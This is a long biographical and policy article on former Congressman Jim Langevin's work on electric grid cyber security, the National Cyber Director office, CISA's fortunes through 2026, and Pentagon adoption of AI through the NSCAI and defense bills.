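# Jim Langevin on Cyber Security, Emerging Technology and AI in Defense

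## Career and early work on cyber security

James "Jim" Langevin (born 1964) is an American Democratic politician who represented Rhode Island's second district in the US House of Representatives from January 2001 to January 2023. While in office, he became one of the House's best-known specialists in cyber security, the protection of computers and networks from intrusion, theft and sabotage. He also worked on how the armed forces should adopt new technology, including artificial intelligence. He did most of this work through hearings, expert commissions and provisions in the annual defense bill.

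### Offices and committees

An accidental gunshot paralyzed Langevin in 1980, when he was 16 and serving in a police youth program. In 1986 he became a delegate to Rhode Island's constitutional convention and its secretary. He sat in the state's House of Representatives from 1989 to 1995, then served as Rhode Island's secretary of state until 2001. For his years as secretary of state, his curriculum vitae gives most space to a public information center and to the optical-scan voting machines that replaced the state's very old ones. His official biography from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission also mentions a report on widespread violations of the state's open meetings law. Langevin later served on the commission, which wrote a national strategy against major cyberattacks.

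Langevin joined the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, in his first year in Congress and stayed on it until he left. He became a founding member of the Homeland Security Committee in 2003 and sat on the Intelligence Committee from 2007 to 2015. All three committees deal with cyber security. Armed Services covers military networks, Homeland Security covers civilian networks and the power and water systems that depend on them, and Intelligence covers foreign spies' operations against both.

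His longest-running post was on the Armed Services subcommittee for emerging threats. *Langevin to Chair Armed Services Subcommittee that Oversees Cybersecurity*, his January 2019 announcement as republished by the local site Progressive Charlestown, lists the subcommittee's subjects as cyber forces and operations, intelligence, science and technology, special operations forces, counterterrorism and several more. He was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, for eight years before becoming chair in 2019, although the CV describes him as "at the helm" from 2011. In 2021 he became chair of the new Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems (CITI), which he led until he retired from the House.

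### How a subcommittee chair gets things done

A House subcommittee cannot pass a law, but its chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which subjects get a hearing and calls most of the witnesses. Agency heads and company executives then have to explain themselves on the record. The chair can also write to agencies and press them to investigate. A committee can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, to inspect an organization's systems.

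Chairs on Armed Services have a stronger power because they help write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. Each subcommittee drafts the part that covers its own subjects. The full committee combines the parts and votes on amendments, the House amends the bill again on the floor, and negotiators settle the differences with the Senate. Because Congress passes the bill every year, members attach measures to it that would probably die as separate bills. The Solarium Commission began this way, in section 1652 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record. The House Armed Services Committee's *Review of the Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2021) is the record of a July 2020 hearing that Langevin chaired on the commission's proposals.

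In his CV, Langevin claims authorship of "hundreds" of NDAA provisions. This is a politician's count of his own work, and many people contribute to most provisions in an NDAA. A ranking member can also get provisions into the bill, by amendment or by agreement with the chair, but does not set the agenda.

### The power grid hearings

Langevin got his first chance to use these tools in 2007, as chair of the Homeland Security subcommittee on emerging threats, cybersecurity, and science and technology. The subcommittee held eight hearings on cyber security in that Congress, according to his office's *Langevin Testifies on Need to Secure Electric Grid* (2008). The hearings on October 17, 2007 and May 21, 2008 dealt with the electric grid.

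The worry concerned control systems, the computers that monitor and run physical equipment such as generators and pumps. Utilities had once kept these systems closed but were now linking them to office networks and the internet, so an intruder might reach the machinery from outside. Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory had destroyed a generator with a cyber attack in an experiment code-named Aurora. In his opening statement in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009), Langevin relayed a warning from officials that the same method could work on larger generators. He added that he had reason to believe the industry had not fully applied the fixes the government had developed.

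His larger complaint was about the reliability standards for the bulk power system, roughly the large power plants and long-distance lines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry's self-regulating body, drafts these standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's draft cyber standards would not have required owners to secure their generation units, distribution units or telecommunications equipment. Langevin thought NERC was wrong to focus on whether the bulk system as a whole would stay reliable, because a blackout in one region could still cut off hospitals, refineries and military bases. He and two colleagues filed objections with FERC. He and Michael McCaul of Texas, the subcommittee's senior Republican, also asked FERC's chairman to investigate how far utilities had carried out the Aurora fixes.

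By the following May his tone had hardened. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security* (2008), he called the handling of Aurora a "disorganized, ineffective response". He blamed press leaks, the Department of Homeland Security's failure to supply technical details, and a halfhearted industry. He accused NERC of giving the committee misleading statements about its oversight of the fixes, and suggested that it might be time for another body to do its job. He also backed FERC's request for more legal power, including to issue orders to grid owners when an attack was imminent.

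The same hearing produced the best evidence against his remedy. At the committee's request, GAO had audited the Tennessee Valley Authority, the country's largest public power company, which served about 8.7 million people, and found that it had not fully put in place appropriate security for its control systems. Langevin took this as typical of the industry. Ginny Brown-Waite, a Florida Republican, argued that a lack of regulation could not be the problem, because the Authority was already subject to federal network security rules and had failed to meet them. Her argument was reasonable for the Authority but is weaker for the private utilities, whose new standards left out much of the equipment in question. It also supports the case for outside audits like the one that exposed the Authority's failings.

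FERC acted on the NERC standards in January 2008. Under NERC's plan, full compliance would not become mandatory until 2010, according to testimony to the Senate Energy Committee. In September 2008 Langevin asked for a law with emergency standards that would become enforceable once an intelligence or national security agency found a threat. He wanted it to cover Alaska, Hawaii, the territories and local distribution lines, all of which lay outside the bulk power system. He had to make this case as a witness because the Energy and Commerce Committee, not his own, handled electricity law. *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman*, by the head of Energy and Commerce, praised Langevin's leadership and agreed that NERC's consensus process was too slow for the threat.

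The law did not follow quickly. Joseph McClelland (2009), FERC's head of electric reliability, testified the next summer that the commission's authority still excluded virtually all grid facilities in certain large cities, including New York. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting the Electric Grid*, the 2011–2012 Congress was still working from a discussion draft. Langevin had drawn attention to the problem and put some pressure on the industry, but he could achieve little more through a committee that had the power to investigate the grid and not to legislate for it.

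### The caucus and the CSIS commission

In 2008 Langevin and McCaul founded the House Cybersecurity Caucus. The caucus was a voluntary group with no power over bills, and it existed mainly to teach House members about a subject that few of them followed. In 2023 Langevin told Adam Janofsky, in *Jim Langevin on how Congress has come 'a long way'*, that high-profile hacks deserved most of the credit for raising awareness.

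The two men also co-chaired a commission that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, set up in August 2007 to advise the winner of the 2008 presidential election. The other co-chairs were Scott Charney, a Microsoft security executive, and Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general then working for the consulting firm Deloitte. The commission received more than 30 briefings from officials and private experts and published its findings in December 2008 as *Securing Cyberspace for the 44th Presidency*.

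The central recommendation of the report's 25 was to run cyber security from the White House. An assistant to the president would direct a new National Office for Cyberspace, and federal agencies would need that office's approval for their cyber budgets before sending them to the president's budget office. Existing agencies would keep their day-to-day work. The commission modeled this on how the government handles the spread of nuclear and other dangerous weapons, where several agencies have major roles and the White House coordinates them. According to a summary by OODA Loop, a security news site, one reason for the change was that the commission doubted the Department of Homeland Security had the capacity for a problem of this size.

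The report declared that "voluntary action is not enough" in private industry. The new office would develop security standards for critical systems, and each industry's existing regulators would write them into their rules. The commission hoped this would avoid both detailed mandates and complete reliance on the market. It also asked for enforceable standards for industrial control systems and an immediate check on government-owned infrastructure, the two issues that the Aurora and Tennessee Valley cases had raised. Other proposals covered stronger proof of identity for access to critical systems, secure products in federal purchasing, and training for the federal cyber workforce.

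In *The Report on "Securing Cyberspace for the 44th Presidency"* (2008), a Columbia University security researcher called the report required reading and its account of the threat superb, but strongly disagreed with some parts.

Barack Obama, then president-elect, had pledged to appoint a national cyber adviser, but Congress took another twelve years to create the office in the form Langevin wanted, with a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director, in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) still puts stronger powers for that office first among its recommendations. The regulatory half of the earlier report made less progress, as the grid bill shows, and Langevin softened his language on regulation. The October 2007 hearing was subtitled "Stronger Regulations are Necessary to Secure the Electric Grid". Five years later, responding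 to a warning about cyber threats from the defense secretary, Leon Panetta, he supported new measures so long as they did not add "unnecessary regulations to business". The two positions are compatible, but utilities would find the second much easier to accept.

### The defense bill of 2012 and the breach of 2015

By 2012 Langevin was in the minority and worked mainly through the Armed Services Committee. Without a chair's power to write the draft, his most direct way to shape the defense bill was to amend it. In May he proposed cyber security amendments to the NDAA, arguing that a bill without them would ignore key parts of what was "fast becoming the biggest threat to our security".

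In June 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees. An early estimate was that 18 million people were affected. Langevin called for the agency's director, Katherine Archuleta, to resign. He said he had seen no evidence that she understood a "central principle of cyber governance", and he objected to her refusal to acknowledge her culpability. She resigned in July.

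The principle was that the head of an organization is accountable for its security and cannot leave it to technical staff. Langevin's reasoning appears in his earlier complaint, at the May 2008 hearing, that information security officers were getting more responsibility but smaller budgets. Security officers do not set those budgets. The CSIS report similarly proposed restricting bonuses at agencies that had not adopted secure identity credentials.

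This rule can be unfair, because an agency head may inherit old systems that no one could repair in a year or two. Langevin himself has said that complete security does not exist. If so, a breach alone cannot show that a leader failed. His statement about Archuleta allows for this, since it focused on her understanding of the job and her refusal to accept blame, both of which can be judged separately from whether the hackers succeeded. The rule still depends on someone outside the agency being able to tell whether a director was neglectful or unlucky.

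### Campaign money

In *The rise of the cybersecurity-industrial complex*, an April 2011 *Washington Examiner* column, Timothy Carney reported that Langevin's two largest sources of campaign money in the 2010 election were General Dynamics and Raytheon, both cyber security contractors. He also reported that McCaul's top five sources included Deloitte and the arms maker BAE, and that Charney's and Raduege's employers stood to gain from public alarm. Carney argued that this conflict of interest should cast serious doubt on their warnings, even if they all meant well. The column includes no reply from Langevin.

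It also gives no amounts. According to Legilist, which compiles campaign filings, Langevin raised about $611,000 from individuals in the 2010 cycle and $474,000 from party bodies and political action committees (PACs), the funds through which companies and unions give. Federal law let a PAC give a candidate at most $10,000 across a primary and a general election, which is under 1 percent of the combined total. Donor rankings often add gifts from a firm's employees, which would raise the share. Langevin also had a leadership PAC, a separate fund that politicians use mostly to support colleagues. ProPublica's *PAC Contributions to Ocean State Political Action Committee (Ospac)* lists $10,000 from Raytheon, $5,000 from General Dynamics, and $10,000 each from the laborers' union and the food workers' union in the same cycle. These figures confirm that both firms were regular donors, but the claim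 that they ranked first and second among donors to his campaign rests on Carney's column.

One obvious explanation is local. General Dynamics owns Electric Boat, which builds parts of the Navy's submarines at Quonset Point, in the district Langevin represented, and Raytheon had a site at Portsmouth in the state's other district. *Investments in Submarine Production Lead to 3,500 New Jobs*, from Senator Reed's office, expected those jobs in a single year, which suggests how much the yard matters to Rhode Island. Langevin sat on the subcommittee that oversees shipbuilding, and his CV takes credit for moving the Navy to multi-year submarine contracts. General Dynamics also gave widely. Roll Call's *General Dynamics PAC Concentrated on Appropriations & Armed Services Committees* (2013) lists Langevin among the recipients, from both parties, of $73,000 given in one month.

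General Dynamics therefore more likely donated because of submarines than because of cyber security. This weakens Carney's inference about Langevin's warnings, but Langevin still had a more obvious conflict of interest, since he helped write defense policy that affected a steady donor's main business in his district. The firm's PAC kept giving to his leadership fund until at least December 2021, for a total of $57,500 according to ProPublica's *PAC Contributions from to Ocean State Political Action Committee (Ospac)*.

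Carney took the argument about the threat itself from Brito and Watkins (2012), who compared the debate over cyber attacks with the claims that preceded the Iraq War. They called this threat inflation, meaning that elites stir up more concern than the danger warrants, and complained that the public could not check the evidence. They were partly wrong about the power grid, because the Aurora test and the Tennessee Valley audit were both public by 2008 and showed real weaknesses. Neither showed that anyone was about to exploit those weaknesses, and Langevin relied on officials and experts for that claim. The CSIS report was more careful than its critics acknowledged, since it identified the immediate risk as economic harm from the theft of companies' designs and data. It also warned about the theft of government data, which occurred in the 2015 breach.

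### Work since Congress

Langevin told Janofsky in early 2023 that he planned to teach and take on several private-sector roles, "a portfolio approach", while staying close to home. He didn't name any companies. He gave the most detail about a cyber security study group at Brown University. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, lists him on the advisory board of its Center on Cyber and Technology Innovation and as a distinguished adviser to CSC 2.0, the project that continues the Solarium Commission's work. He also has an institute at Rhode Island College, where he earned his first degree.

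## Who should direct national cyber defense

After serving on the CSIS commission, Langevin still wanted one White House official to set the government's cyber strategy and press every agency to follow it. That role later became the National Cyber Director.

### The argument for a single director

On July 15, 2020, Langevin testified before the House Committee on Oversight and Reform for his own bill, H.R. 7331. At the hearing, transcribed in *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act* (2020), he pointed out that every department, from Agriculture to Veterans Affairs, depends on secure computers, but very few have cyber security as part of their mission. Security is also hard to measure, so a department head who pays for it has little to show afterwards. The money tends to go to programs that visibly serve the department's purpose, until a serious breach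 occurs.

Mike Rogers, a former Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, had opposed the idea for years but said at the hearing that he had been wrong. He described an agency where outside auditors had found about 25 serious faults in 2019. The auditors planned to check again a year later, and warned only that they might report a "material weakness" in 2020 if the agency delayed further. The agency knew about the faults, but nobody above it was responsible for making it fix them.

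Langevin thought this was because no official had authority over both cyber policy and cyber spending across the government. Nine days after the hearing, he told MeriTalk, a news site on federal technology, that an official with that authority could have prevented the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management. The agency had not encrypted the data, its old systems were hard to patch, and no one from outside told it to fix these weaknesses.

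Congress also had nobody to question about the strategy as a whole. Presidents often refuse to let White House aides testify, citing executive privilege, the claim that advice to the president is confidential. In their joint written testimony, *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act*, Langevin, Gallagher and Spaulding (2020) argued that Senate-confirmed officials can appear before Congress without that difficulty. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, co-chaired the Solarium Commission, and Suzanne Spaulding had led the office that became CISA.

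Langevin concluded that the post should be in the White House and require Senate confirmation. The argument for the White House is stronger, because one department cannot give orders to another. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cyber coordinator, called this the "You're not the boss of me" problem. Langevin and Gallagher defended confirmation partly as a way to make the post permanent, but a law can create a permanent post without requiring confirmation. Confirmation mainly helps Congress by giving it a say in who holds the job and a better chance of questioning that person.

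### From the first bill to the law

Langevin introduced an early version, the Executive Cyberspace Authorities Act, in 2010. Langevin (2020), in the December 7 House floor speech *National Cyber Director Act*, called it the "scaffolding" for the later law and said he had spent nine years trying to pass such a bill. Presidents Bush and Obama voluntarily set up cyber coordinators, and President Trump at first kept the arrangement.

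In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, abolished the coordinator's post, reportedly to remove a layer of bureaucracy. Langevin called this one of the worst decisions ever made in cyber policy, but he also said it finally got his bill passed. Few members of Congress had seen a need to protect the post by law, because they did not expect anyone to eliminate it.

The Solarium Commission supplied the detailed plan. It took its name from an exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams argue for rival Cold War strategies. Four of its fourteen members were legislators, four were executive branch officials and six were outside experts. They met 30 times over eleven months, and their staff held more than 400 interviews. Their March 2020 report made 82 recommendations, which the staff turned into 54 legislative proposals. Its strategy, "layered cyber deterrence", called for persuading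 other states to accept limits on their behavior, making it harder to gain from attacking American systems, and punishing those who attack anyway.

The commission considered a new cabinet department for cyber security and rejected it. A department would have taken years to build, and Spaulding told the committee that it would not have solved the main problem. The worst disputes arose among the Pentagon, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Since neither the Pentagon nor the FBI would hand over its cyber work, the new department would have had to negotiate with both.

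The House added the text of H.R. 7331 to its defense bill in July 2020. The Senate's version called only for further study, so negotiators had to settle the difference. Langevin credited Senator Angus King of Maine, who co-chaired the commission, with doing the most to win the Senate's agreement. Section 1752 of the final bill, one of about 1,300 provisions, created the director's office. Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

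### What the law granted and withheld

Section 1752 makes the director the president's principal adviser on cyber security policy and strategy. The director leads agencies in carrying out the national cyber strategy and coordinates the government's preparation for and response to major attacks. The director also reviews agencies' yearly budget proposals, tells agency heads whether the proposals fit the strategy, and reports to Congress.

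The law gives the director no power to command an agency. Agency heads keep their operational authority, and the director may not direct or interfere with criminal investigations, military operations, intelligence activities or diplomacy. The president can dismiss the director at any time.

The commission had wanted stronger budget powers. Under its plan, the director would certify to the president's budget office whether each agency's proposal matched the strategy, and would review any later transfer that changed a cyber program's funding by more than 5 percent. The commission also wanted the director to know about offensive operations, though it had not asked for control of them, so the government could prepare for possible retaliation against American companies.

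### Objections to the office

James Comer of Kentucky, the oversight committee's senior Republican, worried that a Senate-confirmed director would limit the president's freedom to set policy. Langevin replied that Congress had shaped the White House before by creating the US Trade Representative and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Jamil Jaffer, a George Mason University expert who once worked for Rogers, thought those precedents were less encouraging. He argued that the trade and budget offices work well because the Constitution divides those subjects between Congress and the president. The science and drug policy offices also have Senate-confirmed heads but have achieved less, in his view, because presidents do not regard those subjects as shared. He expected presidents to treat cyber defense as their own responsibility, as they do war. Langevin's examples show that Congress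 can create such an office, but not that a president will listen to its head.

Comer and Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, also objected to more bureaucracy. Gallagher estimated that the office would need about 75 people, in place of the roughly 15 then working on cyber security at the White House, and would cost $10 million to $15 million a year. He called this the least bureaucratic option. It was smaller than a new department, but Jaffer had proposed a senior aide with only 5 to 15 staff and no Senate confirmation. He noted that 75 people would equal a third of the National Security Council staff. The best reply to Jaffer is that the White House had already tried a small team, and reviewing the whole government's cyber budgets takes a larger one.

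The worry about duplication is more justified. The National Security Council staff, who coordinate security policy for the president, could keep their own cyber experts. Langevin and colleagues recommended that other White House offices consult the director early to avoid "uncoordinated, parallel processes", but this was only a request. In January 2021 President Biden appointed Anne Neuberger to the council's staff as deputy national security adviser for cyber, months before the first director, Chris Inglis, took office. The White House then had two senior cyber officials, although Langevin had wanted only one.

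Overlap with CISA was less of a problem. Langevin described CISA as the operational arm, which defends civilian federal networks and deals with private companies day to day. The national cyber director would speak for it in the White House. Spaulding expected this to help, because other agencies often competed with CISA for money and authority, and the director could press for those disputes to be settled.

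The director's limited power over budgets is the most serious gap between Langevin's argument and the law. When Comer asked whether the office would constrain the president's budget, Gallagher said that the director could only flag a concern, and the president would settle any dispute. That answer reassured Republicans, but it also means that a director could have warned the Office of Personnel Management about its old systems but not made it replace them. Jiwon Ma, who wrote CSC 2.0's 2025 review of the commission's recommendations, also found that the director could review agencies' budget submissions but had no authority to align cyber spending across departments. The office also had no mandate to reconcile the conflicting security rules that different regulators impose on the same companies.

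### New committees in Congress

The commission also wanted each chamber of Congress to create a select committee on cyber security, because many existing committees claim jurisdiction over part of the subject. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi opposed this in remarks prepared for a hearing on July 17, 2020. He chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, which was among the committees with the most jurisdiction to lose.

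A week later, Langevin told MeriTalk that such committees would be necessary "in the long-run" and that more coordination would improve oversight. He was not responding directly to Thompson. His experience with the power grid supports his view, because he could investigate the utilities but another committee controlled the legislation. However, members rarely give up authority, and Ma reported in 2025 that Congress had shown "no appetite" for the change. Agencies therefore still answer to many committees, although one cyber director coordinates them.

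### Colonial Pipeline and two unfinished measures

Private companies own much of what the director is supposed to protect. Langevin wanted the government to concentrate on systemically important critical infrastructure, the private systems whose failure would harm the whole country. He told Janofsky in 2023 that an attack on one of these would mean "the country having a bad day", and gave Colonial Pipeline as his example.

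In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Colonial shut down its pipeline as a precaution. The line carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast, and many filling stations in the Southeast ran out. The Aurora test had raised the fear that hackers would reach machinery, but the Colonial attackers caused a regional shortage without reaching the pipeline's machinery.

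Langevin left Congress with two related measures unfinished. One was the Joint Collaborative Environment, a shared system in which intelligence agencies and the most important companies would analyze threat data together as it arrived. He complained that the two sides mostly passed emails back and forth. A pipeline operator might notice a strange login without knowing what it meant, while an intelligence agency might recognize the method without knowing the target. With shared tools, they could connect the two facts in time to act. He expected the system to sit within CISA's existing partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative.

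Such a system depends on companies' willingness to share information, which has become harder to secure. The Trump administration abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had given companies a legal framework for confidential talks with the government. According to Ma, operators then reduced contact with federal agencies because they feared that sensitive data could become public. Better software would not remove that fear, so Congress would also have to restore the legal protection.

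The other measure was a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. In early 2021 Langevin planned to place it in the Commerce Department, where it would collect data on attacks against private companies, according to The Hill's *Langevin hopeful new Armed Services panel will shine new spotlight on cybersecurity*. He wanted it to help companies and agencies decide where to spend their next dollar on security. This addressed the problem he had started with in 2020, that managers neglect security because they cannot measure it. A director can press them to spend more, but without good data neither side knows what to buy. To learn which defenses work, the bureau would have needed data on both the attacks and the defenses companies had when attackers failed or never came.

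### Military cyber forces

Langevin's subcommittee also oversaw US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks. He supported the 2018 presidential memorandum that governs those operations, and the policy of "defending forward", which means disrupting attackers on foreign networks before they strike. He thought the United States had previously been too reserved. He told MeriTalk that taking down a server being used to interfere with an election was within bounds. He urged caution beyond such cases, because other countries might take American actions as permission to attack similar targets in peacetime. He said he received regular briefings on operations under the memorandum, and he called congressional oversight "absolutely essential".

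Langevin did not want the military to do CISA's job. At the 2020 hearing, Gallagher pointed out that Cyber Command and the National Security Agency employed thousands more people than CISA. In 2023, Langevin said CISA should develop enough experts of its own that it would not have to ask Cyber Command for help.

### The director, CISA and the recommendations in 2025 and 2026

CISA has since shrunk. Langevin had expected support for cyber funding to remain broad and bipartisan, but he thought it could still be cut. For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by nearly 17 percent and its workforce by about a third, but the House Appropriations Committee approved $2.7 billion, a 5 percent cut. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* that by June 2026 CISA was preparing to hire hundreds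 of people after a year of layoffs and buyouts.

CISA's standing had fallen too. That October, the agency was absent from the government's newest AI security project (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). It had only an acting director, Nick Andersen, whose legal time limit in the role was running out (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*). Trump then nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir. At his Senate hearing on November 19, LoSapio gave only general answers about how he would rebuild the agency (Geller, 2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

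These cuts help explain the poor results in CSC 2.0's review of October 2025. Ma judged how far the government had carried out the commission's original 82 recommendations:

| Status | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 48% | 35% |
| Nearing implementation | 32% | 34% |
| On track | 12% | 17% |
| Limited progress or significant barriers | 9% | 13% |

The first row shows a drop from 39 recommendations to 29, the first substantial reversal in five yearly reviews. Later papers brought the commission's total to 116 recommendations. According to the review's text, more than three-quarters of these are at or near implementation, but its chart shows 79, or 68 percent.

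CSC 2.0 exists to promote the recommendations it grades, so its judgments are not neutral. It also counts a recommendation as "implemented" once there is a law, an executive order or some other definite action, whether or not the measure made anyone safer. The decline is still informative, because advocates have little reason to understate their success and the review describes specific losses. In August 2025, for instance, the director of national intelligence announced the closure of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. The Biden administration had revived the center, which gave infrastructure companies monthly classified briefings.

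The National Cyber Director's office has lasted better. The Senate confirmed its third director, Sean Cairncross, in August 2025. He oversaw Trump's cyber strategy and started pilot programs to protect water systems. Geller (2026) reports in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that he left in November 2026 after losing favor in clashes with other officials over AI security. Trump named Kirsten Davies to succeed him on the day the news broke (White House, *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director*, 2026).

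This episode gives some support to both Langevin and Jaffer. In 2018 an adviser abolished the coordinator's post, whereas in 2026 the president replaced the director and the office continued, as Langevin had intended. But Cairncross's legal position as principal adviser did not protect his influence once he lost the president's confidence, which is close to what Jaffer had predicted.

Congress may now try to reverse some of the losses. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expected them to examine the CISA cuts aggressively. Nick Leiserson, the former aide whom Langevin credited with turning the director idea into legislation, told two House subcommittees in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026) that Congress should "shore up our institutions" against attacks that use AI.

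## Artificial intelligence in the armed forces: faster adoption and ethical limits

Langevin thought the United States had to adopt military AI faster than its rivals, above all China, and had to do so ethically. Most of his work was aimed at faster adoption. He said much less about what the ethical limits should be or who should enforce them.

### Why he wanted speed

At an industry roundtable in June 2018, Langevin criticized what he saw as the Pentagon's "disjointed, ad hoc approach" to AI. He recalled this criticism at a hearing that December and called keeping the country's technological edge a matter of national security (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, 2019). By then the Pentagon had opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office of about 30 people that built AI tools for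 all the services to share.

He made his strongest statement in June 2023, after leaving Congress. In *Opening Statement of the Honorable Jim Langevin*, Langevin (2023) told the House Intelligence Committee that the country was in a race with "adversaries like China" to develop and use AI, and that the winner would gain a "massive, and potentially insurmountable advantage". He offered no public evidence for this.

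Witnesses at Langevin's hearings supported the idea of a race. Lisa Porter, a Pentagon research official, said in 2018 that the United States was ahead but could lose its lead. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in March 2021 that the lead was small. At a September 2020 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Schmidt had said that algorithms were very difficult to withhold because competitors would discover them anyway. He thought specialized hardware was easier to protect, so an advantage in chips might last longer than one in software. Langevin's case for speed does not depend on a permanent lead, since a lead of two or three years could matter a great deal in a war fought during those years.

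### Why he wanted ethical limits

In March 2021 Langevin singled out the recommendations on building and using AI ethically and with respect for human rights, saying this "is what sets our Nation apart" (House Armed Services Committee, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, developed the idea at the same hearing. He called the technological competition a competition of values and pointed to China's use of AI for mass surveillance and the suppression of minorities.

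Langevin also thought American values had practical benefits. In 2020 he argued that a free society innovates faster because open research draws talented people from abroad. This is a good argument for open universities, but it does not apply to limits on weapons, which may protect civilians without helping anyone innovate.

In 2023 Langevin said that many of AI's developers were among the "staunchest advocates" of regulating it, and that Congress should try to lead on regulation. Developers know how their systems fail, so their support deserves attention, though established companies can also gain from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. He did not say which military uses Congress should regulate.

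### The commission on AI

Langevin got many of his proposals from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). On March 20, 2018, Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the subcommittee on which he was then the senior Democrat, introduced a bill to create a national AI commission. Congress established the NSCAI that August through section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. The commission's subjects included research, talent, global competition, and the ethics and safety of military AI.

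A 2021 press release reproduced by Vote Smart, a site that collects politicians' public statements, jointly credits Stefanik and Langevin with creating the commission. Langevin was more precise in December 2018, when he credited Stefanik's leadership and said he had been proud to join her.

Schmidt chaired the commission and Work was vice chairman. Their 751-page final report, published in March 2021, contained more than 100 recommendations. The commission urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning it would have the foundations in place to use AI throughout the armed forces. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research, and the United States to declare that no machine would ever have authority to order a preemptive nuclear strike.

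Civil liberties advocates objected that the technology industry dominated the commission. Its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, companies that sold computing services to the government or wanted to. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in 2019 for access to the commission's records and meetings, and a federal court ruled that open-government laws applied to both. Schmidt told the 2021 hearing that he no longer worked at Google's parent company, Alphabet, but still owned a large amount of its stock.

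This conflict of interest matters most for the advice on spending. A commission with so many suppliers on it had a reason to recommend that the Pentagon buy more commercial AI, and it did. The advice may still have been sound, since few people outside the industry knew the technology as well. But Langevin's hearings did little to test it. Every witness at the AI hearings of 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022 was either a commissioner or a Pentagon official. He chaired the last three and could have invited a critic who thought the Pentagon should use less AI or adopt it more slowly.

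### Two packages of legislation

In 2020, before the commission had finished its work, Langevin and Stefanik sponsored a package of legislation based on its early recommendations, together with Adam Smith and Mac Thornberry, the senior Democrat and Republican on the full committee. The House version of the defense bill included 11 of the package's provisions, and the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, as enacted, included 13. Most of the 13 concerned the AI workforce. The act also raised the JAIC's position in the Pentagon hierarchy and let it sign its own contracts.

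In 2021, Langevin and Stefanik offered a second package of 11 amendments, this time to the NDAA for fiscal year 2022. The amendments covered subjects from commercial technology to a new Chief Digital Recruiting Officer. The Armed Services Committee adopted them by voice vote, but negotiators could still change or drop any of them.

One amendment dealt with the National Defense Science and Technology Strategy, a document that Congress had first required in 2018. It made four changes:

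- The Pentagon would write the strategy once every four years, to give research time to produce results.
- The strategy would inform the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main statement of its priorities.
- It would have to set both near-term and longer-term goals.
- It would have to put ethical use and responsible development "front and center", in the words of the press release.

Section 211 of the final act made such a strategy a permanent requirement of federal law. The press release dates from the committee stage, so it does not show how much of Langevin's wording survived or what happened to the other ten amendments.

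A strategy can influence weapons indirectly. For example, if it prioritizes AI that can explain its conclusions, officials have grounds to fund that research, and commanders may eventually get systems whose conclusions they can question. But a strategy does not ban the use of any particular weapon. The four-year schedule also suits laboratory research better than AI, which can change a lot before the next edition.

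### Buying software faster

Langevin wanted the Pentagon to buy software differently. Its usual process suits ships and aircraft. Officials fix the requirements years ahead, a contractor builds to them, and improvements arrive in large upgrades. Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told the December 2018 hearing that the process required him to describe results years in advance, when he was trying to plan for the next 90 to 120 days. Congress also provides separate funds for developing, buying and maintaining equipment, although a team that updates an AI model may do all three at once.

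Congress had created a faster "software acquisition pathway" in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020 and was testing a single budget line for software. In March 2021 Langevin asked whether these changes would help. Schmidt called the pathway helpful but not enough, because many software companies wanted to work with the Pentagon and could not find a buyer there. Gilman Louie, another commissioner, said the Pentagon still bought software as though it were hardware and needed staff who knew how to buy it.

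The Pentagon had made some progress by May 2022, when Langevin held the hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The department had merged the JAIC and two other offices under a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Margie Palmieri, the new office's deputy head, described five contract arrangements inherited from the JAIC. Under one of them, about 63 percent of the companies chosen were small businesses or firms outside the traditional defense industry. Another let companies try their products on government data.

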